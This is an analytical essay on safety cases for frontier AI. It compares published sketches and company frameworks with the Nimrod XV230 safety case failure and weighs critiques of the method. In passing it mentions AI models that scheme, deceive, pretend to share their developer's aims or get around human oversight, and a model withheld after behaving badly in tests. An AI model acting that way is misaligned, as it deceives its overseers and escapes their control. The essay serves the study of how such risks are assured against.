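Even a complete set of safety cases under Google DeepMind's framework would leave out some risks. Barrett and colleagues report that the framework has the company test for dangerous capabilities in three categories: misuse, AI research and development, and misalignment. Deliberate misuse of a model that was also scheming would fall between the misuse and misalignment categories. The framework also does not cover harm from a model's honest mistakes or from interactions among many AI systems, although Google DeepMind discusses both elsewhere. Someone who heard that a model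 had passed all its safety cases might reasonably but wrongly assume that they covered these risks.

One of OpenAI's two frameworks, the *Preparedness Framework*, focuses on the safeguards OpenAI expects to need for models more capable than those of early 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI planned to update this framework to bring together its safeguards in training and deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A month later, OpenAI wrote that it was also working on a framework to codify its practices for safety cases.

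OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) responds to California's law on frontier AI and to the EU's AI Act, so it carries more legal weight. Its procedures for assessing and reducing risk apply to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models used internally that might get around human oversight. The September guidelines on safety cases, by contrast, apply only to reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and external deployment, as The Indian Express points out.

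A hospital considering buying an OpenAI model might hear that the company now uses safety cases. Under the September guidelines, such a case would address whether OpenAI could safely keep training the model inside its own closed systems. The hospital needs to know whether the finished model is safe enough for its staff and patients, and would have to ask OpenAI for a separate argument about that.

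## What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case, and how far does the parallel hold?

The safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft is the best-known example of people accepting an unfinished safety case as complete. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers and officials had produced the fleet's safety case about 18 months earlier, and it listed the fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230.

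### The accident

XV230 had just refuelled in the air from a TriStar tanker. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, describes two almost simultaneous warnings, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist elsewhere in the aircraft. He puts them within 90 seconds of the end of refuelling, whereas *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, puts them eleven minutes after it. The accounts otherwise agree closely. The aircraft lost pressure within a minute, the pilots turned towards Kandahar, and about six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. The crew had no chance of controlling the fire, because it was in a part of the lower fuselage they could not reach, which had no automatic fire suppression.

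An RAF Board of Inquiry concluded that escaped fuel had probably ignited on a hot duct. In December 2007 the defence secretary ordered a review of the wider causes, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister. The government published *The Nimrod Review* on 28 October 2009. In its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave agrees with the Board about the duct. Pipes in that part of the aircraft could reach 400 degrees. He thinks the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling, with a leaking fuel coupling as the next most likely source.

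The manufacturers had created the danger in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the original hot-air duct in about 1969. British Aerospace extended the system in about 1979 and installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. The combination that probably destroyed XV230 had therefore existed for about 12 years when work on the safety case began.

### From "Open" to "Tolerable"

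Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

Secondary accounts differ on the dates and cost of the safety case. The Review, as quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, dates the work from April 2001 to March 2005 and puts the cost at more than £400,000. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* counts the four years from the 2002 regulations instead, which would mean the work lasted until the year of the crash. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* mentions consultancy fees of more than £3 million, but these were for "Nimrod Safety Case 2", apparently a separate piece of work. In a 2017 speech,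 Haddon-Cave described the safety case as entirely outsourced to the manufacturers, although his Review attributes the third phase to the ministry. The discrepancy matters because the ministry's team gave the fatal hazard its final rating.

According to the Review's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". In 2017 Haddon-Cave mentioned only the 40%, which he described as risks that nobody had closed off or properly mitigated. The two figures can't simply be added, because a hazard could have both labels, as the fatal one, Hazard H73, did. The share with at least one of the labels was therefore between 40% and just under 70%. For many of these hazards, BAE Systems offered only a vague recommendation for further work.

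At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that it had properly completed its work on the safety case and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open. He later said the signing took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

The ministry, as the customer, could have found the gaps by reading the reports, but its team did not read them carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the most important handover meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Pennington quotes the Review's finding that the officer who signed for the ministry had "failed to check carefully and query what he was signing".

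In the third phase, the ministry's team went through the outstanding risks and rated H73, the fatal hazard, "Tolerable", on a basis that Haddon-Cave calls manifestly inadequate. A check for missing assessments could have exposed the gap in 2004, but once the team had rated the hazard, only someone who knew about the ducts and the refuelling equipment could have seen that the rating was wrong.

Signatures on a safety case also influence people who were not at the meeting. Under the MOD's *SMP12* (2007), a procedure issued the year after the crash, a project uses its safety case to apply to other authorities for approvals such as safety certificates. An official who sees that three organisations took part, one as an independent adviser, could reasonably suppose that at least one had checked the contents. Each organisation involved in the Nimrod safety case could have supposed the same about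 the others.

Haddon-Cave criticised eight people at the three organisations for their part in the safety case, along with two senior figures who presided over years of cuts at the ministry. But he rejected a coroner's remark that the ministry had a "cavalier approach to safety", and attributed the fundamental problems to structure, culture and procedure. BAE Systems' concealment worked partly because nobody who received its work checked it properly.

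### Why did nobody check the work properly?

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. On that assumption, writing the safety case was only paperwork. In his 2013 speech he named two further assumptions: that the safety regime must work because it was so elaborate, and that the ministry could relax once it had handed the job to the aircraft's original manufacturers.

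Thirty years of flying was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Suppose the fleet had a 2% chance (an invented figure) of a fatal fire of this kind each year. The chance of getting through 30 years without one would be 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, so a clean record would be more likely than not even with the hazard present. It would take almost 150 years of flying for the chance of a clean record to fall below 5%, low enough to make one surprising.

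The relevant record was also shorter than 30 years. The refuelling equipment dated from about 1989, so by 2004 the aircraft had flown for only about 15 years in the form that later failed. At the same 2% risk, the chance of 15 uneventful years is about 74%. The RAF also used the aircraft much more heavily from the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, so the risk may have been lower in the earlier years than in 2006.

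There had been warnings as well. Fuel leaks on Nimrods in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. In November 2004 a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thinks should have been a "wake up call". Work on the safety case continued for about four more months, so there was still time to reconsider H73.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for how people come to accept such signs as normal. Her example was the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers had judged a fault in the seals of its booster rockets to be an acceptable risk. Pennington recognised the pattern from a public inquiry he chaired into a 2005 outbreak of E. coli in South Wales, which made 157 people ill and killed one. The butcher responsible had a written hazard analysis, as food hygiene rules required. It gave a physically impossible cooling speed for meat and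 left out the handling of bought-in products, where the outbreak began. The inspectors missed both problems. Documents that exist mainly to satisfy an inspector can evidently fail in much the same way in food hygiene and in military aviation.

The people best placed to challenge the assumption had little or no say. Haddon-Cave said in 2017 that nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had any involvement in the safety case, and that very few people there knew it existed. The Review's summary is slightly milder, and criticises the ministry's team for failing to ensure "adequate" involvement by operators. In either version, the writers did not draw on what the crews who refuelled the aircraft in flight and the mechanics who repaired its leaks knew. After the Board of Inquiry, the RAF commander Sir Clive Loader wrote that air and ground crews know most about how the aircraft fly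 and have the greatest personal interest in their safety.

Years of savings and reorganisation also distracted the ministry. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, traces them to a defence review in 1998. The part of the ministry that supported the aircraft had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. In July 1998, a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had warned of low staffing and declining experience, but officials dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level, emotive comment". The head of the Nimrod project team told the Review that he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a tier of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepts that these pressures partly explain why the safety case received too little attention, but he does not think they excuse it.

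### Paper safety

Haddon-Cave uses the term "paper safety" for documents that declare a system safe without making it safe. He says that safety at the ministry had increasingly come to consist of paper, coloured diagrams and PowerPoint.

The Nimrod was not the only example. Haddon-Cave found twelve shortcomings in military safety cases generally:

- **How people wrote them.** They were too long, their language was obscure, and they gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones.
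- **Who wrote them.** Project teams routinely outsourced the work to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Operators and maintainers contributed too little, and the cost was out of proportion to the risks.
- **How they treated old aircraft.** Writers dug up design documents from decades earlier, and they described the aircraft as designed, ignoring its age and condition.
- **What people did with them.** Organisations produced them only to comply with the rules, auditors checked the process and not the substance, the arguments set out to show that the aircraft was safe, and the finished documents sat on shelves.

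Several of these complaints were already familiar from the railways. A former railway inspector had told Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. Haddon-Cave also drew on the work of York safety engineers, including Kelly, whose seven traps overlap with the twelve shortcomings.

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has seen similar problems in the nuclear industry, and tells its inspectors that the Review "aligns with some of ONR's experience". It has seen writers make an unsupported assumption early in a safety case, for instance that two safety systems are far enough apart to survive the same fire, and then treat it as fact in later sections. It has also seen them defer problems they should have solved to an action plan with uncertain dates. In large cases with many documents,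 people sometimes assume the whole is sound once someone has signed each part. ONR's remedy for unresolved issues is to list them in the safety case with a timescale for resolving each.

Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", to remind people that the purpose is to manage risk and not to assume safety. He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each aircraft type would have one concise case, kept throughout its life. He wanted the cases to be SHAPED, an acronym for succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Clymer and colleagues use "risk case" differently in their proposal for AI, to mean a case written in opposition to the safety case.

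The government accepted almost all of the Review's recommendations, but the new name did not last. The Military Aviation Authority, which the ministry set up in 2010, still calls its documents "Air System Safety Cases". Its manual does reflect the Review's substance. The top-level claim now has two halves, that the aircraft is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely, so a writer can no longer argue from the design alone. In the manual's worked example, a writer first considers claiming that all aircrew are qualified, but training units have to fly with trainees, so the writer instead claims that all aircrew are either qualified or under instruction by qualified instructors. BAE Systems could have made a similar correction in 2004 by claiming only that it had assessed some of the hazards.

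Haddon-Cave told the nuclear industry in 2017 that safety cases are "invaluable tools" when people use them properly, and the Review had recommended that the ministry keep them in a slimmer form. He also believed that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230. That judgement benefits from hindsight, but it is more plausible than most claims of its kind, because the engineers had already identified the hazard and still had to assess it properly and act on it.

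### Comparing the Nimrod with AI documents

The Nimrod crash is a single accident, and Haddon-Cave examined the aircraft's safety case closely because of it. The crash shows the steps by which mistaking an unfinished safety case for a finished one can lead to harm, but not how often it does, because nobody knows how many other unfinished safety cases people have signed without a crash. The table compares those steps with what happens to two kinds of AI document: an openly labelled sketch or template, and a safety case that managers at an AI company approve before a model is trained or used.

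| Step in the Nimrod story | Openly labelled sketch or template | Safety case approved inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems left many hazards open and did not disclose how many | The authors admit the main gaps, though a reader may miss some | Outsiders usually cannot count the gaps |
| BAE Systems presented the work as complete | The authors present it as incomplete or hypothetical | Approval implies that the case is complete enough |
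| The ministry and QinetiQ signed it | Nobody signs it | Named managers approve it |
| The aircraft kept flying | It authorises nothing | A training run continues, or staff start using a model |
| People assumed the aircraft was safe | The argument depends on stated conditions | Managers may assume that a new model is safe because earlier ones were |
| Crews and mechanics had little or no say | The system and its users are imaginary | The company may or may not consult the staff who work with the model |

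The parallel fails in nearly every respect for an openly labelled sketch. Anthropic's 2024 sketches state that their evidence is hypothetical and that nobody should rely on it, and BAE Systems gave no such warning when it presented the Nimrod safety case. The ministry might still have signed after such a warning, but it would have known that the evidence was hypothetical. A sketch also doesn't cover a system already in service, so it could lead to harm only if somebody ignored the label and applied its conclusion to a real system.

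Even when it is labelled as a sketch, an AI safety case resembles the Nimrod case in one way. It usually starts with the claim that the system is safe enough and then looks for arguments to support it. Haddon-Cave criticised military safety cases for working in this direction, and ONR advises inspectors to assume that a plant is unsafe until someone proves it safe. But people can work backwards from the claim without believing it. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues did so in the debate sketch to find out which evidence was missing. Working backwards becomes dangerous when the writers, or the people who will sign the case, are already convinced that the system is safe.

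The comparison becomes closer when a developer turns an outline into a working document. Suppose a company fills in the cyber template for a new model. It runs the tests and enters the scores, but copies the claim that evaluators can underestimate a model in only two ways, which Goemans and colleagues left without evidence. A manager sees a full set of test results and approves the case. The company's next report states that it has completed a safety case for cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues acknowledged the gap in the original template, but it became hard to see once the company filled in the other boxes. ONR describes the same error, in which an early assumption is presented as fact in later pages.

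The Nimrod comparison probably fits the safety cases that OpenAI wants for its training runs better than any other documents AI developers have written about so far. These have the features that made the Nimrod safety case dangerous: people with authority approve them, work continues as a result, and outsiders cannot read most of them. OpenAI also reportedly requires an approved safety justification before software will run certain jobs. The software can confirm that someone signed the justification, but the Nimrod safety case was signed too, and the signatures were no evidence that the aircraft was safe.

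OpenAI's guidelines also contain remedies that the Nimrod project lacked, such as the dissent report. If staff follow them, at least one person will have read the safety case looking for faults. There is no public evidence that any of OpenAI's safety cases conceals open items, but the resemblance to Nimrod is a reason to check.

Google DeepMind's published case for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a less certain match. It left important doubts unresolved, much as BAE Systems left hazards "Open". But Google DeepMind published a list of its doubts, whereas BAE Systems kept quiet about the scale of its open hazards. The comparison would be much stronger if it turned out that managers had relied on the paper to release the model, because they would then have made that decision with the doubts still open.

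Anthropic's risk reports fall somewhere in between. They concern real models, and Haddon-Cave would probably approve of their name, since it does not presume that the models are safe. Whether they resemble the Nimrod safety case depends on facts that outsiders mostly lack, such as who approved each report and what the approvers knew about its gaps.

The "safe anyway" assumption may be the part of the Nimrod story that applies most easily to AI, because it doesn't depend on any particular document. Hundreds of millions of people have used AI models without a catastrophe, and a manager might take this as evidence that the next model will be safe too. The Nimrod calculation shows two problems with this inference. A short record without accidents is weak evidence about the risk of a rare event, and a new model, like an aircraft with new refuelling equipment, has to be judged on a new record.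 Google DeepMind's assumption about models developed between rounds of testing is a limited version of the same inference. It may be reasonable over a few months, but becomes less so as the models change.

AI has so far done better than the Nimrod programme on independent review. QinetiQ, the Nimrod's independent adviser, had access to the reports and did not read them. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case read it closely and found gaps that the company had not pointed out, but they had to rely mostly on published material. An AI company could therefore repeat the Nimrod's failure of oversight even with diligent reviewers, if it showed them only a summary and withheld its list of open hazards.

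## Do sketches do more good than harm?

The main argument for publishing sketches is that anyone can look for gaps in them, whereas a company can keep the gaps in a confidential safety case to itself. Once researchers have written down every claim that a safety case would need, they can see which claims lack evidence and decide what to study next. Outsiders can also object while the system is still hypothetical, when the argument is easy to change and nobody depends on it.

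AISI's 2025 paper *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety*, by Hilton and colleagues, tries to direct research in this way. Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that it sets out open problems, such as which notation to use and which top-level claim to argue for. It also raises the question of how far current training methods reward deception. Anthropic's incentives sketch depends on the answer, because it imagines an experiment in which deceptive answers earn lower rewards on average. A reader of both documents would know which experiment to run and which result would be worrying.

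The criticism by Feakins and colleagues is evidence that sketches let outsiders object early. They could point to a missing step in the cyber template's argument about novel attacks only because Goemans and colleagues had published the whole tree. It is harder to show that sketches lead to better evidence. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, an Apollo Research paper that Feakins and colleagues survey, appeared in 2024, and Google DeepMind published its tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro for scheming in 2025. This order is consistent with sketches prompting real tests, but Google DeepMind might have run these tests anyway.

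### Releasing early and improving later

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues more generally for publishing unfinished work. He wants AI companies to develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing its problems and revising it. He was writing about if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models turn out to have certain dangerous capabilities, but much of his reasoning also applies to sketches.

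Karnofsky thinks the alternative is a very long wait, because a mature understanding of AI risk could take decades. Risk assessors at a nuclear plant can concentrate on accidents that would damage the reactor core, but an AI company has to consider a much broader and vaguer set of risks. For chemical and biological weapons alone, it would need to know which steps of the work its model could help with, for which weapons and which people, and whether it could stop those people from stealing the model. Karnofsky thinks firm answers to some of these questions may not arrive until dangerous models already exist.

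He also warns people who work this way not to confuse it with risk management in mature industries. Early versions will often lack explanation and justification. He suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists its most important open questions and eventually resolves them. A sketch can list its open questions when it is published, and most have, but it takes years to find out whether anyone resolves them.

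People can also learn less from writing a sketch than from adopting an if-then commitment. A company that adopts a commitment has to apply it to its own models and discovers what doesn't work, while people writing a sketch find only the problems that they or their critics can think of. Karnofsky's comparison with an early product therefore fits a research safety case better, since that includes real tests. His argument for haste also supported sketches more strongly in 2024 than it does now. Developers have since published arguments and test results about real models, so another outline about an imaginary one would probably add less.

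### Borrowed authority

Feakins and colleagues think that frontier AI researchers use the name and reputation of safety cases but have not adopted enough of the practice. The two founding papers recommend safety cases partly because the nuclear industry, aviation and others use them. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a good reason only if AI researchers also adopt techniques those industries rely on. Otherwise, they write, the researchers should find another description for their work, which is presenting evidence of safety when a model is ready for release.

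Their biggest omission is risk management throughout a system's life. Aircraft engineers test engines against bird strikes, but an engine is safe to fly mainly because of the decisions they made while designing it. In much of the AI work, as Feakins and colleagues describe it, researchers infer that a model is safe from the fact that its developer looked for problems at the end of development and found none.

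They give an example of the kind of record they would prefer. A model can help with weapons because its training data includes information about them, and there is too much data for the developer to remove all of that information. The developer therefore trains the model to give answers that people approve of, including refusals. Some harmful requests still get through, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including side effects such as flattering users, which training on human approval can cause. The record shows readers what the developer tried at each stage and why it stopped there.

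Feakins and colleagues find a little of this in Hilton and colleagues' paper. They object to its proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because decisions at different stages of development affect one another. They also object to its implication that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture are relevant only to less capable systems. They suggest that the need for a safe organisation grows as a model becomes more capable and harder to understand.

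They warn that without this background of risk management, safety cases for AI could become what Haddon-Cave called paper safety. But they credit the AI researchers with "significant rigour" in their evaluation methods, say the researchers evidently do not aim to produce documents that merely confirm a decision, and think the researchers' work could become an important part of safety evaluation.

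Feakins and colleagues do not object to sketches as such, since their own paper contains one. It is a GSN diagram whose top-level claim is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Below this claim are two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. Each has controls during development, at release and afterwards. They take the evidence from published research and do not apply the argument to any particular model. They object instead to the belief that an argument about release is sufficient.

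One part of their criticism does count against existing sketches, even correctly labelled ones. People learn from a sketch what a safety case should contain. If the sketch has no hazard analysis and hardly mentions how the developer built the model, a company that fills in every blank will produce a safety case with the same omissions. The criticism applies to some sketches more than others. Two of the debate sketch's four steps are about training, and Feakins and colleagues don't include it in their list of work that neglects development.

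OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, which came out after the paper, have the opposite omission because they cover training and exclude deployment. A company that combined them with the misuse example would address both stages, but it would still lack the single argument about the whole system that Feakins and colleagues want.

The established methods don't transfer to AI perfectly either. Safety engineers usually measure a risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. They turn to a British legal principle that requires an operator to reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. No finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so a strict reading would forbid the release of any model with even a tiny chance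 of causing one. Someone would first have to put a finite value on the catastrophe or set a limit on its probability, and AI researchers have not agreed on either.

### Does arguing for safety distort people's judgement?

Ryan Greenblatt makes a different complaint in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025). He thinks writing a safety case is bad for researchers' judgement because they have to argue that a model is safe. Their employer would want the document to make the company look good, and Greenblatt thinks the company would very likely carry on even if the researchers failed to produce a convincing case. He also doubts that companies will write serious safety cases that hold up against the risks he worries about most.

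Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports containing all the important evidence for and against danger, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees. Independent experts would review each report and comment on anything the company had removed. The report would not have to include an estimate of the risk, as long as readers could make their own.

Greenblatt considers the obvious objection that the burden of proof should be on the developer. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be sparse, and a company can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass it. When there is little evidence, a company that has to argue for safety fails, but it can seem free to proceed if others have to argue for danger. He agrees that the burden belongs with developers, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones, and he doubts that a poor safety case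 would alarm people into acting. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with that doubt. The public explanation was that the model had behaved badly in tests, and nobody reported that a safety case had failed.

Greenblatt still thinks developers should plausibly try to write a safety case, include it in the risk report and let reviewers criticise it there. Feakins and colleagues see little disagreement, since in their field the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development. The two sides would probably ask a company for much the same evidence, but they differ over whether the company should also have to draw a conclusion from it.

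A risk report can mislead people too. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's revised policy, finds some kinds of risk conspicuously missing from a 104-page risk report. It recommends a section called "Risks Not Considered" that explains each omission in a sentence or two. A sketch would benefit from the same section.

Safety engineers had been arguing about bias for years before Greenblatt wrote. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, reserves the term "safety case" for an argument that a system is safe. Her criticism, as *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* summarises it, is that people who start from that conclusion are prone to confirmation bias. Hobbs writes that researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Leveson also objects to assurance after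 the fact, a point she returned to in a 2020 white paper. The web page *Nancy’s White Papers* introduces that paper by saying that people put a lot of effort into assuring systems whose design is already complete.

Part of this dispute is about how to define a safety case. If it is defined as an argument for safety, it is bound to be one-sided. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* uses a broader definition, under which a good safety case also examines why the system may be unsafe. BlackBerry QNX's engineers had some success with this approach in 2018. Writers can therefore reduce the bias without giving up safety cases, though nobody has shown that they can remove it.

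Peter Wilkinson, who worked for Britain's offshore safety regulator from 1991 to 2001 and was the main designer of Australia's, reviewed Leveson's paper in 2011. He agrees that confirmation bias is an important problem, but he relies on the reader of a safety case to correct it. He says that Britain and Australia put great emphasis on having the regulator challenge each safety case rigorously, and he thinks Leveson gives this too little attention. He adds that their regulators seem to have had higher status and better salaries than their American counterparts.

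Wilkinson helped to build the system he is defending, so he may be too generous to it, but the reply is sensible. It also shows how much a safety case depends on a capable regulator. *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016) cites an argument that the American petrochemical industry should not copy the British approach because the American regulator lacked the resources. Frontier AI is in an even weaker position, because everyone who can veto a training run under OpenAI's guidelines works for OpenAI, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case had no power to stop anything.

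Bias is probably a smaller problem in sketches than in decision safety cases, because no product release depends on a favourable conclusion. But researchers may be attached to a method, and a team that has spent years on interpretability has a reason to imagine that its experiments will turn out well. Anthropic at least told its readers that it had imagined optimistic results, which lets critics outside the company do part of the regulator's job, although they can't compel anyone to answer them.

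### Do finished safety cases improve safety?

If finished safety cases do little for safety, sketches that help people write them are worth less than they seem. The evidence that safety cases improve safety is poor. Sujan and colleagues drew on a 2011 review of six British industries, in which experts summarised the literature on their own industry and colleagues checked the results. They found that industries had adopted safety cases because it seems obvious that stating the reasoning is better than leaving it implicit. Nobody had shown that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. These findings come partly from insiders, since Sujan's co-authors include Kelly and Habli, who have done much to develop the method.

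Their evidence from particular industries is mixed:

- **Chemical plants.** A review of British rules that require safety cases at hazardous sites found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents.
- **Railways.** Serious train accidents per mile continued to decline after privatisation, when Britain introduced railway safety cases. The safety cases may have helped, but the decline had begun earlier and much else changed at the same time.
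- **Aircraft certification.** Civil aircraft have extremely low accident rates, and their certification does not require safety cases.
- **Offshore oil and gas.** A study in Australia and New Zealand found shortcomings in how companies used safety cases, but people in the industry still accepted them as the most effective approach.

Leveson claimed in 2011 that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that data from the North Sea do not support her. Those data begin in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore rules took effect, so they cannot show what the rules changed. He prefers a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the rules had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations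 in such a structured way before writing a safety case. However, the review was about perceived benefits, and opinions on safety culture and cost were mixed.

Accident statistics are unlikely to settle whether safety cases reduce major accidents, because such accidents are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an industry has one every ten years on average and that safety cases would halve the rate. The chance of having at most one accident in 20 years would be about 41% without safety cases and 74% with them. Someone who was 50% confident that safety cases work this well, and otherwise thought they did nothing, would be only about 64% confident after seeing at most one accident in 20 years with safety cases. Real industries also change their equipment, owners and rules in that time, which makes the comparison even weaker.

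Habli, Alexander and Hawkins therefore want researchers to compare safety cases with other uses of the same money and effort. They outline a study of aircraft software in which engineers would write a safety case, keep a detailed log of hazards, or follow an existing software standard. Researchers would look first for a better understanding of how software failures cause hazards, and then for fewer safety incidents over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would make little difference to a familiar braking system but would help with an aircraft that taxis by itself. If true, this would be encouraging for AI, which is also new and unfamiliar, but the study was only a proposal.

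Habli and colleagues also point out that safety cases are very unlikely to have no effect, because they use time and money that could have gone to other safety work. Sketches do this too, since the researchers who write them could be running experiments. A sketch that identifies the right experiment is easily worth a few weeks of their time, but the tenth outline of a similar argument may not be.

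Sujan and colleagues recommended that healthcare, where safety management was less mature than in the other industries, use safety cases mainly to set out the risks, and only later, if at all, to prove to a regulator that those risks were acceptable. Greenblatt proposed something similar for AI nine years later. Sketches also suit this purpose, since they can show where the risks and uncertainties are even if finished safety cases turn out to be no better than the alternatives.

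### Which harms have happened, and who would bear them?

Some of the harms in this debate have happened in other industries, and some are still only fears. The table separates them.

| Harm | Evidence so far | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on an unfinished safety case and an accident follows | The loss of Nimrod XV230; no known accident from an AI sketch | The people who use the system or live with its effects |
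| Paperwork takes the place of safety work | Reports from several industries, with no measurement of how much harm it did | Workers, customers and neighbours |
| An official or a buyer takes a sketch as proof that a model is safe | No clear example in the policy documents and news reports examined earlier | Patients, citizens and others affected by the decision |
| Writers become less alert to danger because they are arguing for safety | A well-founded concern about safety cases in general; no study of AI sketches | Mostly people outside the company |
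| Developers copy a sketch's omissions into a finished case | Plausible, with no known example | Users and the public |

The reports of paperwork replacing safety work are the most relevant to AI companies. Sujan and colleagues describe carmakers whose bulky files did little more than comply with the letter of a standard, and defence projects whose staff maintained the argument instead of the safety of the system. They also warn that a chemical company may hire consultants to write a standard report and never examine its own risks. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* calls this a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

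These harms came from documents that companies had to produce to operate. A sketch is voluntary and authorises nothing, so it can't do the same damage directly. It could do so indirectly if a company learned from sketches how to write something that looks convincing, or if a government required safety cases before anyone could check them.

Clearly labelled sketches have probably done more good than harm so far. They have given critics something specific to criticise and researchers a list of missing experiments. No one has traced an accident or a bad decision to a sketch, but this is weak evidence that they are harmless, because sketches have existed for only about two years and a mistaken decision by an official or a company might stay secret for longer.

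The benefits and the risks also fall on different people. Researchers gain publications and better questions, and developers gain a method they can use. If false reassurance led to the release of a dangerous model, many of the victims might never have used it or heard of safety cases. Sujan and colleagues observe that people object most strongly to a preventable accident when its victims had no part in the activity, such as families living near a plant that leaks poison. The researchers who write sketches are therefore poorly placed to decide for everyone that a small chance of being misread is acceptable, particularly when a clearer title or a warning in the abstract would reduce that chance with almost no effort.

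## How can an unfinished safety case be kept from passing as a finished one?

Engineers in the nuclear and defence industries routinely write unfinished safety cases. They tie each document to a stage of the project and to the next step it supports, which reduces the risk that readers will mistake it for a finished case.

ONR's guidance to inspectors, which it reissued in June 2026, describes how a nuclear safety case typically develops. At the early design stage, it is mostly "a statement of future intent, claims, and principles". By the time the plant operates, the case needs fully developed arguments and evidence.

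| Stage | Typical name | What the case has to show | Next step it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early design | Preliminary safety case | The main hazards, the safety objectives and, broadly, how the design is likely to meet them | Detailed design |
| Before construction | Pre-construction safety case | That the detailed design meets the objectives, with a list of any work still needed to confirm this | Building the plant |
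| Before operation | Pre-commissioning or pre-operational safety case | That the plant as built meets the safety criteria, with a justified list of anything nobody can demonstrate yet | Testing the plant, then running it |
| Operation | Plant or station safety case | That the operator has settled the remaining issues from testing and reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable | Running the plant within stated limits, with regular reviews |

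A project may combine or divide these illustrative stages, but ONR expects an adequate case for each stage before the next one begins. If an issue remains unresolved, the company has to justify going ahead and plan how to resolve it. Before construction, for example, it must be confident that the layout will not rule out safe operation, because a layout is hard to change once the building is up.

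The names help too. Nobody is likely to cite a "pre-construction safety case" as proof that a reactor runs safely.

A defence project's safety case is in outline form at the concept stage because there is little technical data, according to the MOD's *Safety Cases During the Project Life Cycle* (2011). The project team must still show that it understands the risks, has found feasible safety targets and can manage the safety case through the later phases. It must also list the unknowns and its assumptions, and justify how it will deal with them. The outline supports a request to pass the "Initial Gate", after which the team studies possible designs in more detail.

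At the "Main Gate", the team compares the safety of those designs and shows that it can control the risks of the one it chose. A report on a single option may conclude that the option cannot be made tolerably safe. Trials need their own safety case report before they start. To enter service, the complete system must be safe within defined limits, with training and support in place.

The guidance gives outside authorities more power as the danger grows. It lists nobody outside the project team who can veto the safety case at the first two gates, but the authorities responsible for trials and for release to service can each refuse approval. One weakness is that the officials who scrutinise the proposal at those first two gates read only a short summary of the safety case report, so they could miss a condition that appears only in the full version.

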